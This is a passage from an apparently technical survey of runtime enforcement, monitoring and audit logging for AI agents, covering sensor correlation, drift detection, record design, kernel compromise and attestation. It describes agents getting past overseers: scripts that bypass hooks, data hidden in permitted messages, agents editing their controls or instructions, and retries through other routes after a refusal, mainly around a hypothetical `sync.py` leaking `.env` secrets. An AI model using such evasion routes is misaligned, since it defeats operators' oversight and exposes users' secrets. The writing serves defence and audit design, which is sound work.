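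Wu lists ten faults in the observer, even though it was read-only. For about two months, its test suite wrote invented failures into the real history. The program that started it never loaded the setting for "on" mode. Without a check before the change, the observer would have stayed in shadow mode while its operators believed it was on. On the first day of "on" mode, the findings were reported as affecting the scores, but the scores hadn't changed. An operator who switches a Tetragon policy from "monitor" to "enforce" should likewise try a forbidden action afterwards to confirm that the switch worked.

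Another fault would have made two instruments disagree. The observer's list of failure codes was out of date. If every job had failed to parse its output one day, the observer would have recorded no serious problems while a separate watchdog raised an alarm. The disagreement would have been a nuisance to investigate, but it would have exposed the error in the record. Wu's team found the fault earlier by reading the code.

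### How often two sensors miss the same action

The value of a second sensor depends on whether it misses the same actions as the first. Suppose an enforcer and a separate monitor each miss a share p of prohibited actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each sensor misses 5% of the actions it should catch (p = 5%), both miss 0.25% of them when the misses are independent and 5% when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 2.6% (0.25% + 0.5 × 4.75%).

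The table applies this to 20,000 prohibited actions, of which the enforcer fails to stop 1,000.

| Correlation | Missed by both | Not stopped, but recorded by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (0.25%) | 950 |
| 0.1 | 145 (0.7%) | 855 |
| 0.5 | 525 (2.6%) | 475 |
| 1 | 1,000 (5%) | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between the two sensors' misses nearly triples the number of actions that leave no record. At 0.5, the monitor finds slightly less than half of the actions the enforcer missed. That could still justify a second sensor, but an operator who multiplied the two miss rates would expect the monitor to find 95% of them.

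The monitor doesn't reduce the number of prohibited actions that happen, which is 1,000 in every row. If it could also block actions, only those in the middle column would get through, but the two sensors together would wrongly stop more harmless actions than either alone. If each stopped 5% of harmless actions, and their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, together they would stop about 7.4%.

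Two sensors that share no code can still have correlated misses, because the same actions may be hard for both to detect. Suppose one prohibited action in ten happens inside a script, and each sensor misses half of those and nothing else. Each then misses 5% of all prohibited actions. Even if each sensor misses a random half of the scripted actions, independently of the other, both miss 2.5% of all prohibited actions, ten times the 0.25% expected if their misses were uncorrelated overall. An attacker who knew this would always use a script, and a quarter of the attacks would then escape both sensors.

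A second sensor should tend to miss different actions from the first, and choosing a different supplier may not be enough to ensure this. Two kernel monitors that identify files by path can both miss access to a file through a hard link. A sensor's position can also matter. Wu's records show that 16 of 24 past incidents in one system left no trace in the text that users received, so a second program reading the same text would also have missed all 16.

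An operator cannot calculate the correlation between the two sensors' misses from their logs alone, because actions that both sensors missed appear in neither log. The operator also needs a set of known prohibited actions, such as planted ones.

### Drift within permitted actions

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) gives a different argument for separate measurement, which would apply even if the enforcer missed nothing. Suppose an operator approves an agent that mostly reads e-mail and occasionally sends some, but months later it mostly sends. Each message is permitted, so the enforcer blocks none of them, even though the agent is no longer doing what the operator approved.

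Fernandez writes A₀ for the set of runs that were admissible when the operator approved the agent. The enforcement signal g(τ) is 1 if run τ contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Fernandez assumes that the checks behind g judge actions one at a time against fixed rules. The theorem is that nobody can work out from g whether a run belongs to A₀. In formal terms,

A₀ ∉ σ(g)

where σ(g) contains the only four sets that g can identify: no runs, all runs, the runs with a violation and the runs without one.

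The core of the proof follows David and colleagues' reasoning about runs that look the same to a monitor. When one run is inside A₀, another is outside it, and neither contains a violation, g is 0 for both, so no calculation from g can tell them apart.

This limit applies to verdicts, not to sensors. The harness hook that allows an e-mail also receives the tool's name, and a log of those names would show the shift from reading to sending. Fernandez's own solution, the Invariant Measurement Layer, calculates its score from this kind of event and a stored profile of the agent's early behaviour. A shared sensor could supply those events. The theorem supports keeping the permitted events and analysing them separately, which doesn't require a second set of hooks.

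The assumption about single actions also excludes more enforcers than Fernandez allows for. ActPlane's labels, Agenra's quotas and BPFENCE's flags all make a verdict depend on earlier events, although Fernandez holds that every practical enforcement mechanism he knows of satisfies the assumption. BPFENCE can also count events within a period, so a similar rule in the harness could raise an alert when an agent sends more than 30 messages in a day. Such a rule would catch the e-mail drift, but not drift that whoever wrote the rule had not thought of. Fernandez is right that an enforcer needs some reference to the approved behaviour to recognise departures from it in general.

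The theorem also has a gap. It requires only that A₀ contain some runs and leave out others. Suppose an agent can only read and delete, the sole rule forbids deleting, and the operator considers a run admissible if and only if it contains no deletion. A₀ then meets the theorem's conditions, but g identifies it perfectly, because g is 0 for exactly the runs in A₀. The proof fails where it replaces the forbidden actions in an inadmissible run with permitted ones and assumes the result is still inadmissible. It needs the extra premise that some rule-abiding run falls outside A₀. That is true of the e-mail agent, and probably of most agents with broad permissions, but a tightly restricted agent may be unable to leave A₀ without breaking a rule.

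### How quickly the drift score responded

Fernandez's score combines three measurements: how far the current mix of tools has moved from the mix at approval, the average risk rating of the tools used, and how far the depth of delegation has moved from its usual level. In the simulations, an agent chose among six tools, behaving normally for 50 steps and then gradually changing. The change counted as detected when the score reached 0.20.

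| Test | Steps from the start of the drift to detection |
|---|---|
| Riskier mix of tools, 300-step run | 206 |
| Deeper delegation, 300-step run | 80 |
| Change of context, 300-step run | 208 |
| The same three over 1,000 steps | 744, 286 and 752 |
| Events sent through a live n8n workflow | 9, at a threshold of 0.30 |
| LangGraph agent, six runs | 126 on average |

Fernandez reports that the drift was detected within 9 to 258 steps of its start. The 258 figure includes the steps before the drift began, so the actual delay was 208 steps. The range also leaves out the longer simulations, where detection took longer, probably because the same change was spread over more steps. A slow drift, the kind people are also least likely to notice, could therefore continue for hundreds of actions before the score responds.

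The enforcer found no violations in any of these tests because their design ruled violations out. The two forbidden tools were not among the six that the simulated agent could choose, and delegation never came near the limit of ten levels. The LangGraph test also replaced the language model with a stand-in that picked tools from fixed probabilities. The results therefore illustrate the theorem, but they are not evidence of how real agents drift or how often that drift stays within the rules.

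False alarms are harder to judge. In one simulation, the score was already 0.15 before the drift and 0.22 after it, with the threshold in between. Fernandez gives no false-alarm rate for long runs without drift.

A conventional anomaly detector, which compared the agent's recent tool use with its past tool use, reacted to the same events. For the riskier mix of tools, the detector's score peaked at 0.39, then fell to 0.27 as the new behaviour became part of the history used for comparison. This is a good reason to store a fixed profile at approval. Both methods used the same stream of events.

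That stream has to include permitted actions, which conflicts with one of the main ways a shared sensor reduces overhead. Tetragon does so by discarding uninteresting events in the kernel. In Rice's demonstration, a program opened a file that the policy did not name, and the log showed the program starting and ending but not the read. BPFENCE's alerts cover only violations. An operator who wants to measure drift could keep a running count of each kind of permitted action instead of a full log. Fernandez's score would need little more than those counts and the depth of delegation.

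### Mixed designs

Operators can share some of the sensing layer and duplicate the rest. For `sync.py`, a kernel sensor could block the connection and record the refusal, while a gateway outside the machine logs every connection that leaves it. The gateway doesn't need labels or information about `.env`. If it logs a connection that is missing from the kernel's full connection log, the kernel sensor has a gap. The gateway would not help if the agent deleted a local file, so the operator would need a different second source for that, such as comparing disk snapshots.

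Another option is to share the rules but separate the hooks. Prempti, a tool from Falco's developers, checks a coding agent's tool calls against Falco rules before they run and returns a verdict. It runs as an ordinary service, without root privileges or kernel modules. In their demonstration, the agent tried to read and write where it wasn't allowed, and Prempti blocked both attempts and returned an explanation. Falco's kernel monitoring could use similar rules to record the script operations that a hook on tool calls misses. A badly written rule would still cause errors in both.

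The operator can also run two separate analyses on the events from one sensor. An inline check gives a quick verdict, and a slower process reads the same events later to look for drift or recheck the verdicts. The slower process can find actions that the inline check misjudged, but not actions that the sensor never received.

| Situation | Arrangement it favours |
|---|---|
| The rules concern files and processes on one machine, and the operator is still adjusting them | One shared sensor, starting in monitor mode |
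| The main worry is careless agents rather than attackers | One shared sensor, with occasional planted violations |
| The judgement takes a language model or a person too long to make inline | Shared events with separate analysis |
| The operator wants to detect drift within permitted actions | Shared events, including permitted ones, and a fixed profile |
| A single missed action could do lasting harm, or an attacker may look for gaps | A shared sensor and an independent record from another position |
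| An auditor or customer has to rely on the record | An observer that cannot block and that other people administer |

If an operator can afford only one sensor, a shared one is usually the better choice, because a monitor that cannot block lets every prohibited action take effect. A second sensor is most useful where the first has known gaps. For a coding agent, that is often the network boundary, because data that has left the machine is hard to get back and a gateway can record outgoing data no matter which program sent it.

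## Making the record match what was enforced

Sharing a sensor removes one cause of mismatches between what is logged and what is blocked, but a log line such as "`sync.py`: blocked" can still be wrong. The code that wrote the line may not have made the decision, or the line may refer to an outdated version of the rule. The line can also be ambiguous, because people use "blocked" to mean that a request was refused, that an operation failed, or that a leak never happened.

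### Four records of one action

When an agent runs `sync.py`, software can record the action at four points, and each record can exist without the next.

| Record | In the `.env` example | Why the next record may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The model asks the harness to run `python sync.py` | The user presses Stop before the check finishes |
| Verdict | The harness allows the call | The machine is out of memory, so Python never starts |
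| Attempted execution | The script reads `.env` and tries to connect to the outside server | The kernel refuses the connection, or the server is offline |
| Effect | The server stores the file's contents | This is the last record |

A later record can also exist without an earlier one. If the machine's task scheduler starts `sync.py`, the attempted execution has no matching request from the model. If the harness's check crashes and fails open, the script runs without a verdict.

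One run can also contain several verdicts. For example, the harness may allow `python sync.py`, and the kernel may then refuse the script's connection. A log with both an "allow" and a "deny" for that run is correct, as long as each entry identifies the action it covers.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate for agents' tool calls whose audit log contains only verdicts. The log can prove that the gate allowed an upload but not that the upload happened, so a separate log has to cover executions and their effects. Fatmi leaves out execution events because they do not show why an action went ahead. A traffic log would contain the same upload whether a rule permitted it, no rule covered it, a person approved it or the check failed.

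This design requires tools to reject any call that arrives without proof of a verdict. Fatmi reports that none of the listed attempts to bypass the gate succeeded. But a separate coverage measure, which falls whenever something runs without valid proof, was 99.93% in normal operation. Fatmi attributes the gap to injected faults and malformed requests, but by the measure's definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts ran without valid proof.

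Tallam proposes linking the records instead. The decision point writes one record for each decision, and each enforcement plane then notes in that record whether it carried out its part. An auditor could then find an e-mail that the decision point allowed but the network plane never sent. Comparing that record with the actual changes, as *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes, could also reveal an approved action that silently failed or changed the wrong file.

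### How a log and a verdict drift apart

The simplest cause of a mismatch is separate code for deciding and logging. A developer might add a rule that refuses connections from subagents and forget the line that logs the refusal. Or the logging code might look up the agent's name after the decision and get the wrong one.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) prevents both mistakes by building the verdict and its audit entry in the same branch of code, from the same data. It issues a short-lived signed token for each permitted call, and a gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool. The token contains the audit entry's identifier, so an auditor can trace the token back to the decision. If a call is refused, the system records the exact reason in an audit entry and issues no token.

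The log entry records permission to act, which the agent may never use. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds. If the agent presents it after 31 seconds, the gateway refuses the payment, but the log still contains the approval. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list three components that write to the shared log, and the gateway is not among them. An operator would therefore want the gateway to record which calls it forwarded.

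The record can also be wrong if a separate process evaluates the action again. Vigil, an open-source tool from the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, blocks file access, connections and new processes on Linux. According to the institute's *Runtime security for AI agents*, kernel hooks look up each path or address in a table of blocked entries and refuse any match. A background process outside the kernel then evaluates the event against a profile of allowed behaviour and logs "ALLOW" or "BLOCK". The architecture diagram in the institute's *vigil* shows this process writing its block decisions to the table that the hooks read.

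The documentation therefore describes two evaluations, which could disagree. Suppose `sync.py` connects to a forbidden address that is not yet in the table. The hook allows it, but the background process then finds that the connection violates the profile, adds the address to the table and logs a block. The log would contain a block for a connection that succeeded, and the kernel would refuse only the next attempt. This could not happen if the operator filled the table in advance or if the log used the hook's own verdict, but the documentation does not specify whether either is the case.

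ActPlane avoids a second evaluation because its software outside the kernel only formats the kernel's matches. However, the kernel reports each matched rule by number, while ActPlane keeps the rules' names and explanations outside the kernel. If an operator reloaded the policy and rule 7 changed, the software could label an action refused under the old rule 7 with the new rule's name, unless the event also identified the policy version.

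*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the version problem in a prototype called AgenticRei. With each decision, the prototype stores the rule that matched and a hash of the loaded policy, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the policy's source files change. Suppose the kernel refuses a connection at 11:59 and the operator permits that address at noon. An auditor who checked the refusal against the afternoon's policy would wrongly conclude that the kernel had made a mistake. The hash lets the auditor identify the earlier version, provided someone has kept a copy.

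The policy hash does not preserve the facts behind a decision. AgenticRei logs the names of a request's attributes without their values. If it controlled the shared budget of 100 euros, its record might show that the rule used the month's total but not that the total was already 60. Faramesh also stores a hash of those facts. Its record is

r = (seq, h(A), v(P), h(S), d, t, prev)

where seq is a sequence number, h(A) a hash of the action, v(P) the policy version, h(S) a hash of the relevant facts, d the verdict, t the time and prev the hash of the previous record. With these, software can repeat the evaluation later and check that it gives the same verdict. Fatmi claims that this needs no data beyond the record itself, but nobody can turn a hash back into a policy or a budget total, so the operator has to store the originals as well.

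Faramesh records each action in a canonical form, so differently written versions of the same call become identical before the check. In Fatmi's example, three calls that send the same e-mail produce the same hash, even though one lists the fields in a different order and another has a trailing space in the body and an extra empty field. The trailing space hardly matters in an e-mail, but in a file name it can mean a different file. If the check covers the cleaned-up name and the tool receives the original, the record describes an action that never happened. Faramesh guards against this by binding the permission to the hash, which the tool has to match before it acts.

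Canonical forms also affect counts. Fatmi sent one million copies of a request through 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice because the system keeps one final decision per hash. This is useful for payments, but the count of final decisions would be one no matter how many times the agent sent the request.

Finally, a correct record can be lost on its way to the log. Kernel monitors usually pass events to other software through a fixed-size buffer. If events arrive faster than the software can read them, the buffer fills and the kernel drops new ones. The hook can still block an action whose event is dropped, but the operator then has no record of the block. A hash chain built by the reading software won't reveal the loss, because it links only the events that software received. If the hook assigned each event a sequence number, a dropped event would leave a visible gap.

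Operators also leave out records deliberately to save space. *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026) allows a busy system to keep only a sample of its records, as long as it logs every halt and every switch between executing and halting. Anyone calculating rates from such a log has to correct for the sampling. For example, if a system refuses 50 actions, permits 9,500 and logs every refusal but only one in 100 of the permitted actions, the log holds 50 refusals and 95 permissions, so the refusal rate appears to be 34% when it is really 0.5%.

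AgentCap and ActPlane take the record directly from the decision, which prevents many errors when the record is written. Faramesh and AgenticRei store information that lets someone check the decision later. A designer could combine the two approaches, for example by adding a policy hash to the entry that AgentCap builds alongside its verdict.

### When one missing field leaves a rule undecidable

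A log can be accurate and still not show whether an agent complied. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, allow three results when an auditor checks a rule against a log: comply, violate or undecidable. They prove that if a required field is missing from every relevant step, the rule is undecidable. In symbols, if F(π) is the set of fields that rule π requires and L is the log, then

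some f in F(π) is missing from every relevant step in L ⇒ π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means undecidable. The proof is simple, because it follows almost directly from what "required" means, but the result matters when a designer chooses what to log.

Suppose one log lists every process that read `.env`, and a gateway logs the address and size of every outgoing connection but not the process that made it. An auditor cannot link the reads to the connections, and so cannot tell whether the agent followed a rule that data from `.env` must not reach the network, however many connections are logged. Adding the process identifier to the gateway log would help only with later runs.

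If the field is missing from only some steps, the auditor may still be able to prove a violation, since one complete trace of a leak is enough. Proving compliance is harder because any connection with a missing field could be a leak.

Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log separately from the share of required fields that each entry contains. A log that lists every database call but omits the queries scores well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

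The auditor may also need a record of the steps before an action. In one of their examples, a policy check blocks an e-mail, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the e-mail that was sent, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. The auditor would have the same problem if `sync.py` failed to reach one server and then sent its data through another.

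Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents generate, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote each part. The method identified the right agent for 82% to 87% of the tokens (the small units of text that models process), but it cannot check whether anyone followed a policy. Designers therefore have to choose the record's fields before the agent runs, starting from the rules they expect to audit.

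### Why audit-mode counts change under enforcement

Operators often run a policy in audit mode first to estimate how many actions it will block. But blocking an action changes what the agent does next, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

Suppose an operator runs the same 1,000 tasks three times, with a rule that blocks any process that has read `.env` from connecting to outside servers. All the numbers here are invented. In 100 of the tasks, the agent tries to make a forbidden connection that would send out secrets.

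| | Audit mode | Enforcement with a bare error | Enforcement with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a first attempt | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| What happens next | 60 agents connect once more to finish the upload | 60 give up, 30 retry three times, 10 use a route the hook misses | 90 give up, 8 retry once, 2 use a route the hook misses |
| Rule matches in the log | 160 | 190 | 108 |
| Tasks in which secrets leave | 100 | 10 | 2 |

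From the audit-mode log, the operator might expect 160 refusals and no leaks. When the block returns a bare error, there are 190 refusals, and the secrets still leak in 10 tasks. When it returns an explanation, there are 108 refusals and two leaks. The number of matches is a poor measure of how well the block works, because it rises above the audit count with a bare error and falls proportionally much less than the leaks do with an explanation.

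A small example of this effect appeared in ActPlane's test, where the version with explanations detected violations in about two more traces than the version with bare errors. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents changed their approach after a first refusal, which gave the engine another chance to detect a violation.

A refusal can also change later verdicts even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. AgentCap keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses the right to make changes after the second and all its permissions after the third. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal would rule out payments. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 of them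 to get from 0.56 back to 0.8.

Labels like ActPlane's produce the opposite effect. Suppose one rule forbids reading `.env` and another forbids connections from any process that has read it. In audit mode, the read succeeds, the process acquires the label, and its later connection matches the second rule. Under enforcement, the kernel refuses the read, so the process never acquires the label, its later connection doesn't match the second rule, and that rule's count falls.

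Replaying old records under a stricter policy has the same limitation. Fatmi proposes using Faramesh's log to identify which past actions a new policy would have refused, without running the agent again. This works for a single action, but after the first refusal the agent might have taken different steps, so the rest of the recorded run doesn't reliably show what would have happened.

Audit mode is still useful for finding harmless actions that a rule would block and for estimating how many runs would reach a first refusal. To learn what happens after a refusal, the operator has to enforce the policy, perhaps starting with a random share of low-risk tasks.

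The log also has to record which mode applied to each action. AegisBPF, a Linux security tool, falls back to audit mode when the kernel lacks the hooks it needs for blocking, according to its project entry on bestpractices.dev. The same rule could therefore block a connection on one machine and only log it on another.

### A minimal record

The fields below would let an auditor follow an action through all four records. The example is a refused connection from `sync.py`, on the agent's second attempt.

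| Field | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number from the hook | 4812 | A gap reveals a lost event |
| Run, action and previous attempt | Run 31, action 9, retry of action 8 | Links the request to its outcome and to earlier refusals |
| Process, agent and user | Process run 77, coding agent, Maria's account | Process numbers get reused, and an agent may share a user's account |
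| Original request | `python sync.py` | Shows what the model asked for |
| Action as checked | Connect to 203.0.113.7, port 443 | Shows what the verdict covered |
| Facts used | Label "secret", acquired from `.env` | Lets an auditor repeat the decision |
| Policy hash and rule | Hash 9f2c…, rule 7 | Identifies the rule in force at the time |
| Mode | Enforce | A match in audit mode stops nothing |
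| Verdict and time | Deny, 14:03:22 | Shows what the control decided and when |
| Execution result | Refused before connecting | Separates a refusal from a late kill or a crash |
| Effect and its source | No data sent, gateway log | Separates a confirmed result from an assumption |
| Hash of the previous record | 41be… | Reveals later changes to the log |

The system should save the verdict before it releases the action and add the execution result afterwards. If the machine crashes in between, the auditor will find a verdict without a result and know that the action may have happened. In Fatmi's tests, writing the record took a median of 0.71 milliseconds, about a third of the total decision time.

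Some facts are too sensitive to copy into a log. For the `.env` rule, recording the label is enough, and storing the file's contents would create another place the secrets could leak from. Replacing a short secret with an ordinary hash gives little protection, because an attacker can hash every likely value and compare the results.

Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection against tampering in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. AgenticRei's log is append-only, and Faramesh's is hash-chained. A signature also lets an outsider verify the log without relying on the system that produced it. Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, a firewall that checks each tool call and produces signed, chained records with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

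The agent should not be able to write to the log. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a cloud platform that runs agents at a lower hardware privilege level than the software that keeps the log. Omega also protects the log from the cloud operator. But a signature on a log entry proves only who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, so the signature will still be valid if the logging software records a block that never happened.

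The effect field needs separate values for "none" and "unknown". If the kernel refuses a connection, the system can record "none", because that attempt sent no data. If the kernel allows the connection, the effect is "unknown" until the gateway or the receiving server provides evidence. Recording "success" because the script exited without an error would again confuse an attempted execution with an effect.

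## Handling missed actions and failures of the sensing layer

With one shared sensing layer, an action that does not reach any hook is not logged. A day with no logged violations can therefore mean that the agent followed the rules or that the sensor missed its violations.

No rule fired in the 28 unsafe workplace and assistant tasks that ActPlane failed to stop, so an operator with only ActPlane's own record would have found no violation. Zheng and colleagues could count these cases because a separate evaluator scored the state of the workspace after each task. In some, the harm was in a chat message or the contents of a file, which ActPlane is not designed to assess. Others involved changes inside service containers. ActPlane had a suitable rule for those changes, so Zheng and colleagues attribute the misses to the coverage of the hooks rather than the policy.

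### Routes that bypass the hooks

Designers tend to assume complete mediation without proving it. ActPlane's guarantee covers only the events that reach its hooks. Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy engine that evaluates each step before the agent takes it, and call this interception "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant". An agent that can run code might start a process or contact a service without going through the engine. The engine may also receive a generated script as a single step, as the harness does with `sync.py`.

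Kaptein and colleagues also distinguish enforced compliance, in which no action can run without a verdict, from voluntary compliance, in which the agent could skip the check. In their reference implementation, from the company Kyvvu, agents call the engine before each step. Whether this counts as enforced depends on whether an action can still run when the agent doesn't make the call. If it can, the engine has no record of the action.

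*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) presents a monitor for agents' outgoing messages that depends on its host in a similar way. One hook covers text, but the application that runs the agent has to supply another for images and sound. Without the second hook, attachments never reach the monitor's filters.

Operators can rarely list every route an agent might find, so it is better to make the routes they miss useless. Suppose a firewall outside the agent's machine allows traffic only to a gateway. If the kernel sensor misses a connection from the script `sync.py`, the script still can't reach an outside server directly, and the gateway records any attempt to connect through it. For this to work, the firewall has to cover every kind of traffic, including DNS lookups.

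For services that require a login, the gateway can also hold the credential, as Millstone and colleagues' proxy does. A script that bypasses the gateway then has no password, so the service rejects it. This doesn't protect against an attacker's own server, which will accept a stolen file from anyone. But it leaves less to steal, because passwords held in the gateway no longer need to be in `.env`.

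Default denial applies the same idea to files and programs. It allows only listed actions, so it blocks actions nobody anticipated, which a list of forbidden actions would let through. The drawback is that it can keep an agent from doing its work. When Joos and Pradel refused everything outside a fixed list, their agent fixed only 8% of the bugs. For high-risk deployments, Kaptein and colleagues suggest a narrower restriction, either limiting the agent's ability to execute code or confining that code to the governed environment. They add that the infrastructure has to impose this limit, because a policy engine cannot block actions that never reach it.

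### Actions that match no rule

A hook can also receive an action that no rule matches, for example when a rule names `git` and the agent uses another program. A rule that names the protected file or address is harder to avoid.

Even that rule doesn't help when an agent hides data in a permitted action. Metere considers an agent that conceals data in an ordinary-looking message to an address on the permitted list. A scanner that looks for known secrets finds none. Metere's monitor rewrites messages to remove places where data could hide, and limits how much hidden data could still get through. Metere doesn't claim that this stops every leak, because an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

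To enforce the limit, the monitor keeps a balance of bits for each destination, which refills at a set rate. It estimates how many hidden bits a suspicious message could carry and deducts them from the balance. When the balance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. For example, text in base64, a common way of writing binary data as letters and digits, carries at most 6 bits per character, so a 256-bit encryption key fits in 43 characters. If the balance starts at zero and refills at 8 bits an hour, sending that key would take at least 32 hours, which gives the operator time to notice the delayed messages.

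That calculation assumes the monitor recognises the text as suspicious and estimates its capacity correctly. Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, tested the monitor against fifteen methods of hiding data in text, images, sound and the timing or size of messages. The monitor reduced the hidden capacity to zero wherever it could do so without ruining the content. Metere also wrote the fifteen methods, so the result is weaker evidence about methods the monitor's designer did not have in mind.

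### Controls that the agent can change

An agent that runs under a user's account can often edit whatever that user can edit, which may include the harness's settings and log. Running the control under a separate, more privileged account, as ActPlane does, protects against this. The protection fails if an attacker gains control of the kernel or misuses `CAP_BPF`, the Linux permission to load eBPF programs, both of which Zheng and colleagues leave out of scope. An agent that runs as the machine's administrator would normally have that permission, so ActPlane would offer little protection against it.

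Zheng and colleagues also exclude the rule compiler from the parts that have to be correct, arguing that a bug in it weakens only the agent's own rules. This seems to understate the risk, because the operator's rules also pass through a compiler before they reach the kernel. A compiler that dropped a condition could weaken a prohibition as easily as guidance. The same concern applies to the program that writes kernel matches to a file, because if it crashes, the kernel may keep refusing connections without any record.

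In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the engine can detect some changes to the agent. It stores a hash of the agent's definition when the operator registers the agent, computes the hash again at the start of each task, and rejects the agent if the hashes differ. An agent that altered its own instructions halfway through a task would go undetected until its next task began.

To protect the log, the operator can send each entry to another machine as soon as the hook produces it, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. A hash chain kept only on the agent's machine reveals an edit in the middle of the log but not the removal of the last entries, because the remaining chain is still valid. To detect that removal, the other machine needs at least the most recent hash.

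### A compromised kernel

If an attacker controls the kernel, every hook inside it is suspect. *MITRE's New Framework* (Fuhriman, 2026) describes such a failure. In a test attack, malicious activity went undetected because someone had silently disabled the eBPF program that logged system calls. The kernel verifies an eBPF program when it loads, but according to Fuhriman, most tools stop checking it after that. Fuhriman gives no details of the test and works for Invary, a security company that sells a product for checking running kernels, but the failure is plausible.

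Fuhriman's proposed answer to this problem is a draft from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with the US government. MITRE (2026) released it for public review on 16 July 2026, with Invary among its collaborators. The draft, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* by Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), is broader than Fuhriman's title suggests. Confidential computing uses the processor to isolate a program's memory, even from the company that runs the machine. Remote attestation lets an outside party verify what is running there, using a report that the hardware signs. Most systems attest only when they start, but the framework repeats the check every 60 seconds by default.

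Each check can cover the machine's hardware and firmware, the software it loaded, and its behaviour since then. For the kernel, the runtime evidence consists of hashes of two tables that direct system calls and interrupts, a list of loaded modules, and a deeper examination of kernel memory. The framework mostly treats eBPF as a tool for collecting evidence, and none of this evidence is specific to loaded eBPF programs.

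The draft addresses part of Fuhriman's case. The platform's vendor, not the customer, defines the expected versions of the kernel and the monitoring software, so a customer's employee can't approve a tampered monitor. Spina and colleagues also warn that the table hashes and the module list do not reveal hooks that a privileged attacker adds while the system runs. They recommend comparing the active hooks with an expected list, and require implementations that don't do this to disclose the gap. Such a comparison should also reveal a missing logging hook, if the list includes hooks of that type.

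A check that runs inside a compromised kernel could return false results. The framework therefore allows the component that judges the evidence to run at a higher hardware privilege level than the kernel it examines. An attacker could still make a change and undo it between two checks. If the framework uses only process and network events, it also can't detect data hidden in permitted connections.

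In a pattern that Spina and colleagues call state-gated I/O, a separate service waits for the checks to pass before releasing the keys a program needs to decrypt data or reach storage, and revokes those keys when a check fails. An agent on a compromised machine would then lose access to protected data even if no hook on that machine could stop it. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) points out that an attacker may still use a credential the program has already received until it expires or someone revokes it, so short lifetimes matter.

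All of this remains a proposal. The threat model defers testing its defences on a working implementation, and MITRE invited comments on its draft *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* until 31 August 2026. For an operator choosing a sensor today, the useful parts are the list of expected hooks and the rule that a machine must keep proving its condition to retain its keys.

### Noticing a silent sensor

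According to MITRE's threat model, no protocol can force a compromised reporter to reveal that an attacker controls it. The framework therefore treats silence as a failure. It uses two timers because either end of the reporting chain can stop. If the machine stops supplying evidence, the program that publishes the results reports a failure. If that program also stops reporting, the organisation receiving the results stops trusting the machine.

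Spina and colleagues recommend waiting twice the reporting interval before withdrawing trust from a machine. If reports are due every 60 seconds and a sensor fails one second after reporting at 14:00:00, the machine would stay trusted until 14:02:00. `sync.py` can upload a small file in far less time. The timer limits how long an agent can work without a sensor, but it can't protect a file uploaded before the timer expires.

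The reports also need protection against imitation, because an attacker could otherwise record a healthy report and resend it every minute. In the framework, each report has a signature, a timestamp and a counter that only goes up, and the receiver rejects any report whose counter is not higher than the last one it accepted. A restart resets the counter, so the receiver stops relying on earlier checks and requires a complete new one.

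The same kind of counter can reveal lost events if the receiver also checks for skipped numbers. A test that only rejects old numbers would accept a jump from 41 to 44, even though two events are missing. If the last events before a quiet period are lost, no gap appears until the next event arrives. Including the latest event number in each heartbeat solves this, because a receiver that has events up to 41 and gets a heartbeat with the number 43 can detect that two are missing.

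A heartbeat sent by the program that forwards the log will continue even after someone has removed the hook, so it doesn't show that the hook is working. A more informative heartbeat starts with a harmless action that the hook should catch, such as opening a marker file once a minute. The receiver raises an alarm if the event doesn't arrive. This tests the path from the hook to the log, but only for that kind of action.

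| What the operator notices | What it may indicate | What it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No heartbeat | The sensor, its machine or the network has failed | A sensor that runs but misses some actions |
| A gap in the event numbers | Events that the hook produced and the log lost | Actions that never reached the hook |
| A missing entry for the marker file | Someone has removed or disabled the hook | Gaps in other hooks |
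| A hook missing from the expected list | Tampering, or a failed update | A hook that is in place but has a faulty rule |
| An action in the receiving service's log only | A route that bypasses the hooks | Harm that stays on the agent's machine |

Only the last row can expose an action that no local hook received. Suppose the mail server lists 212 messages from the agent in a day, and the harness log lists 209. The three extra messages may have come from a script that contacted the mail server directly. The comparison works only if the agent has its own mail account, because if it shares Maria's, she could have written the extra messages herself.

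Spina and colleagues apply the same principle to the attestation reports. The results also go to a public append-only log, so a mismatch reveals a reporter that sends one result to the customer and a different one to the log. As with any second sensor, this helps only to the extent that a single failure does not stop both records.

### When a failed check becomes permission

Often nobody has chosen whether a control fails open or closed. Metere describes how ordinary error handling can determine this instead. The system that the monitor plugs into lets a program register a check that runs before each message is sent. If the check raises an error, the system discards the error and sends the message. This keeps one faulty plug-in from holding up all the agent's messages.

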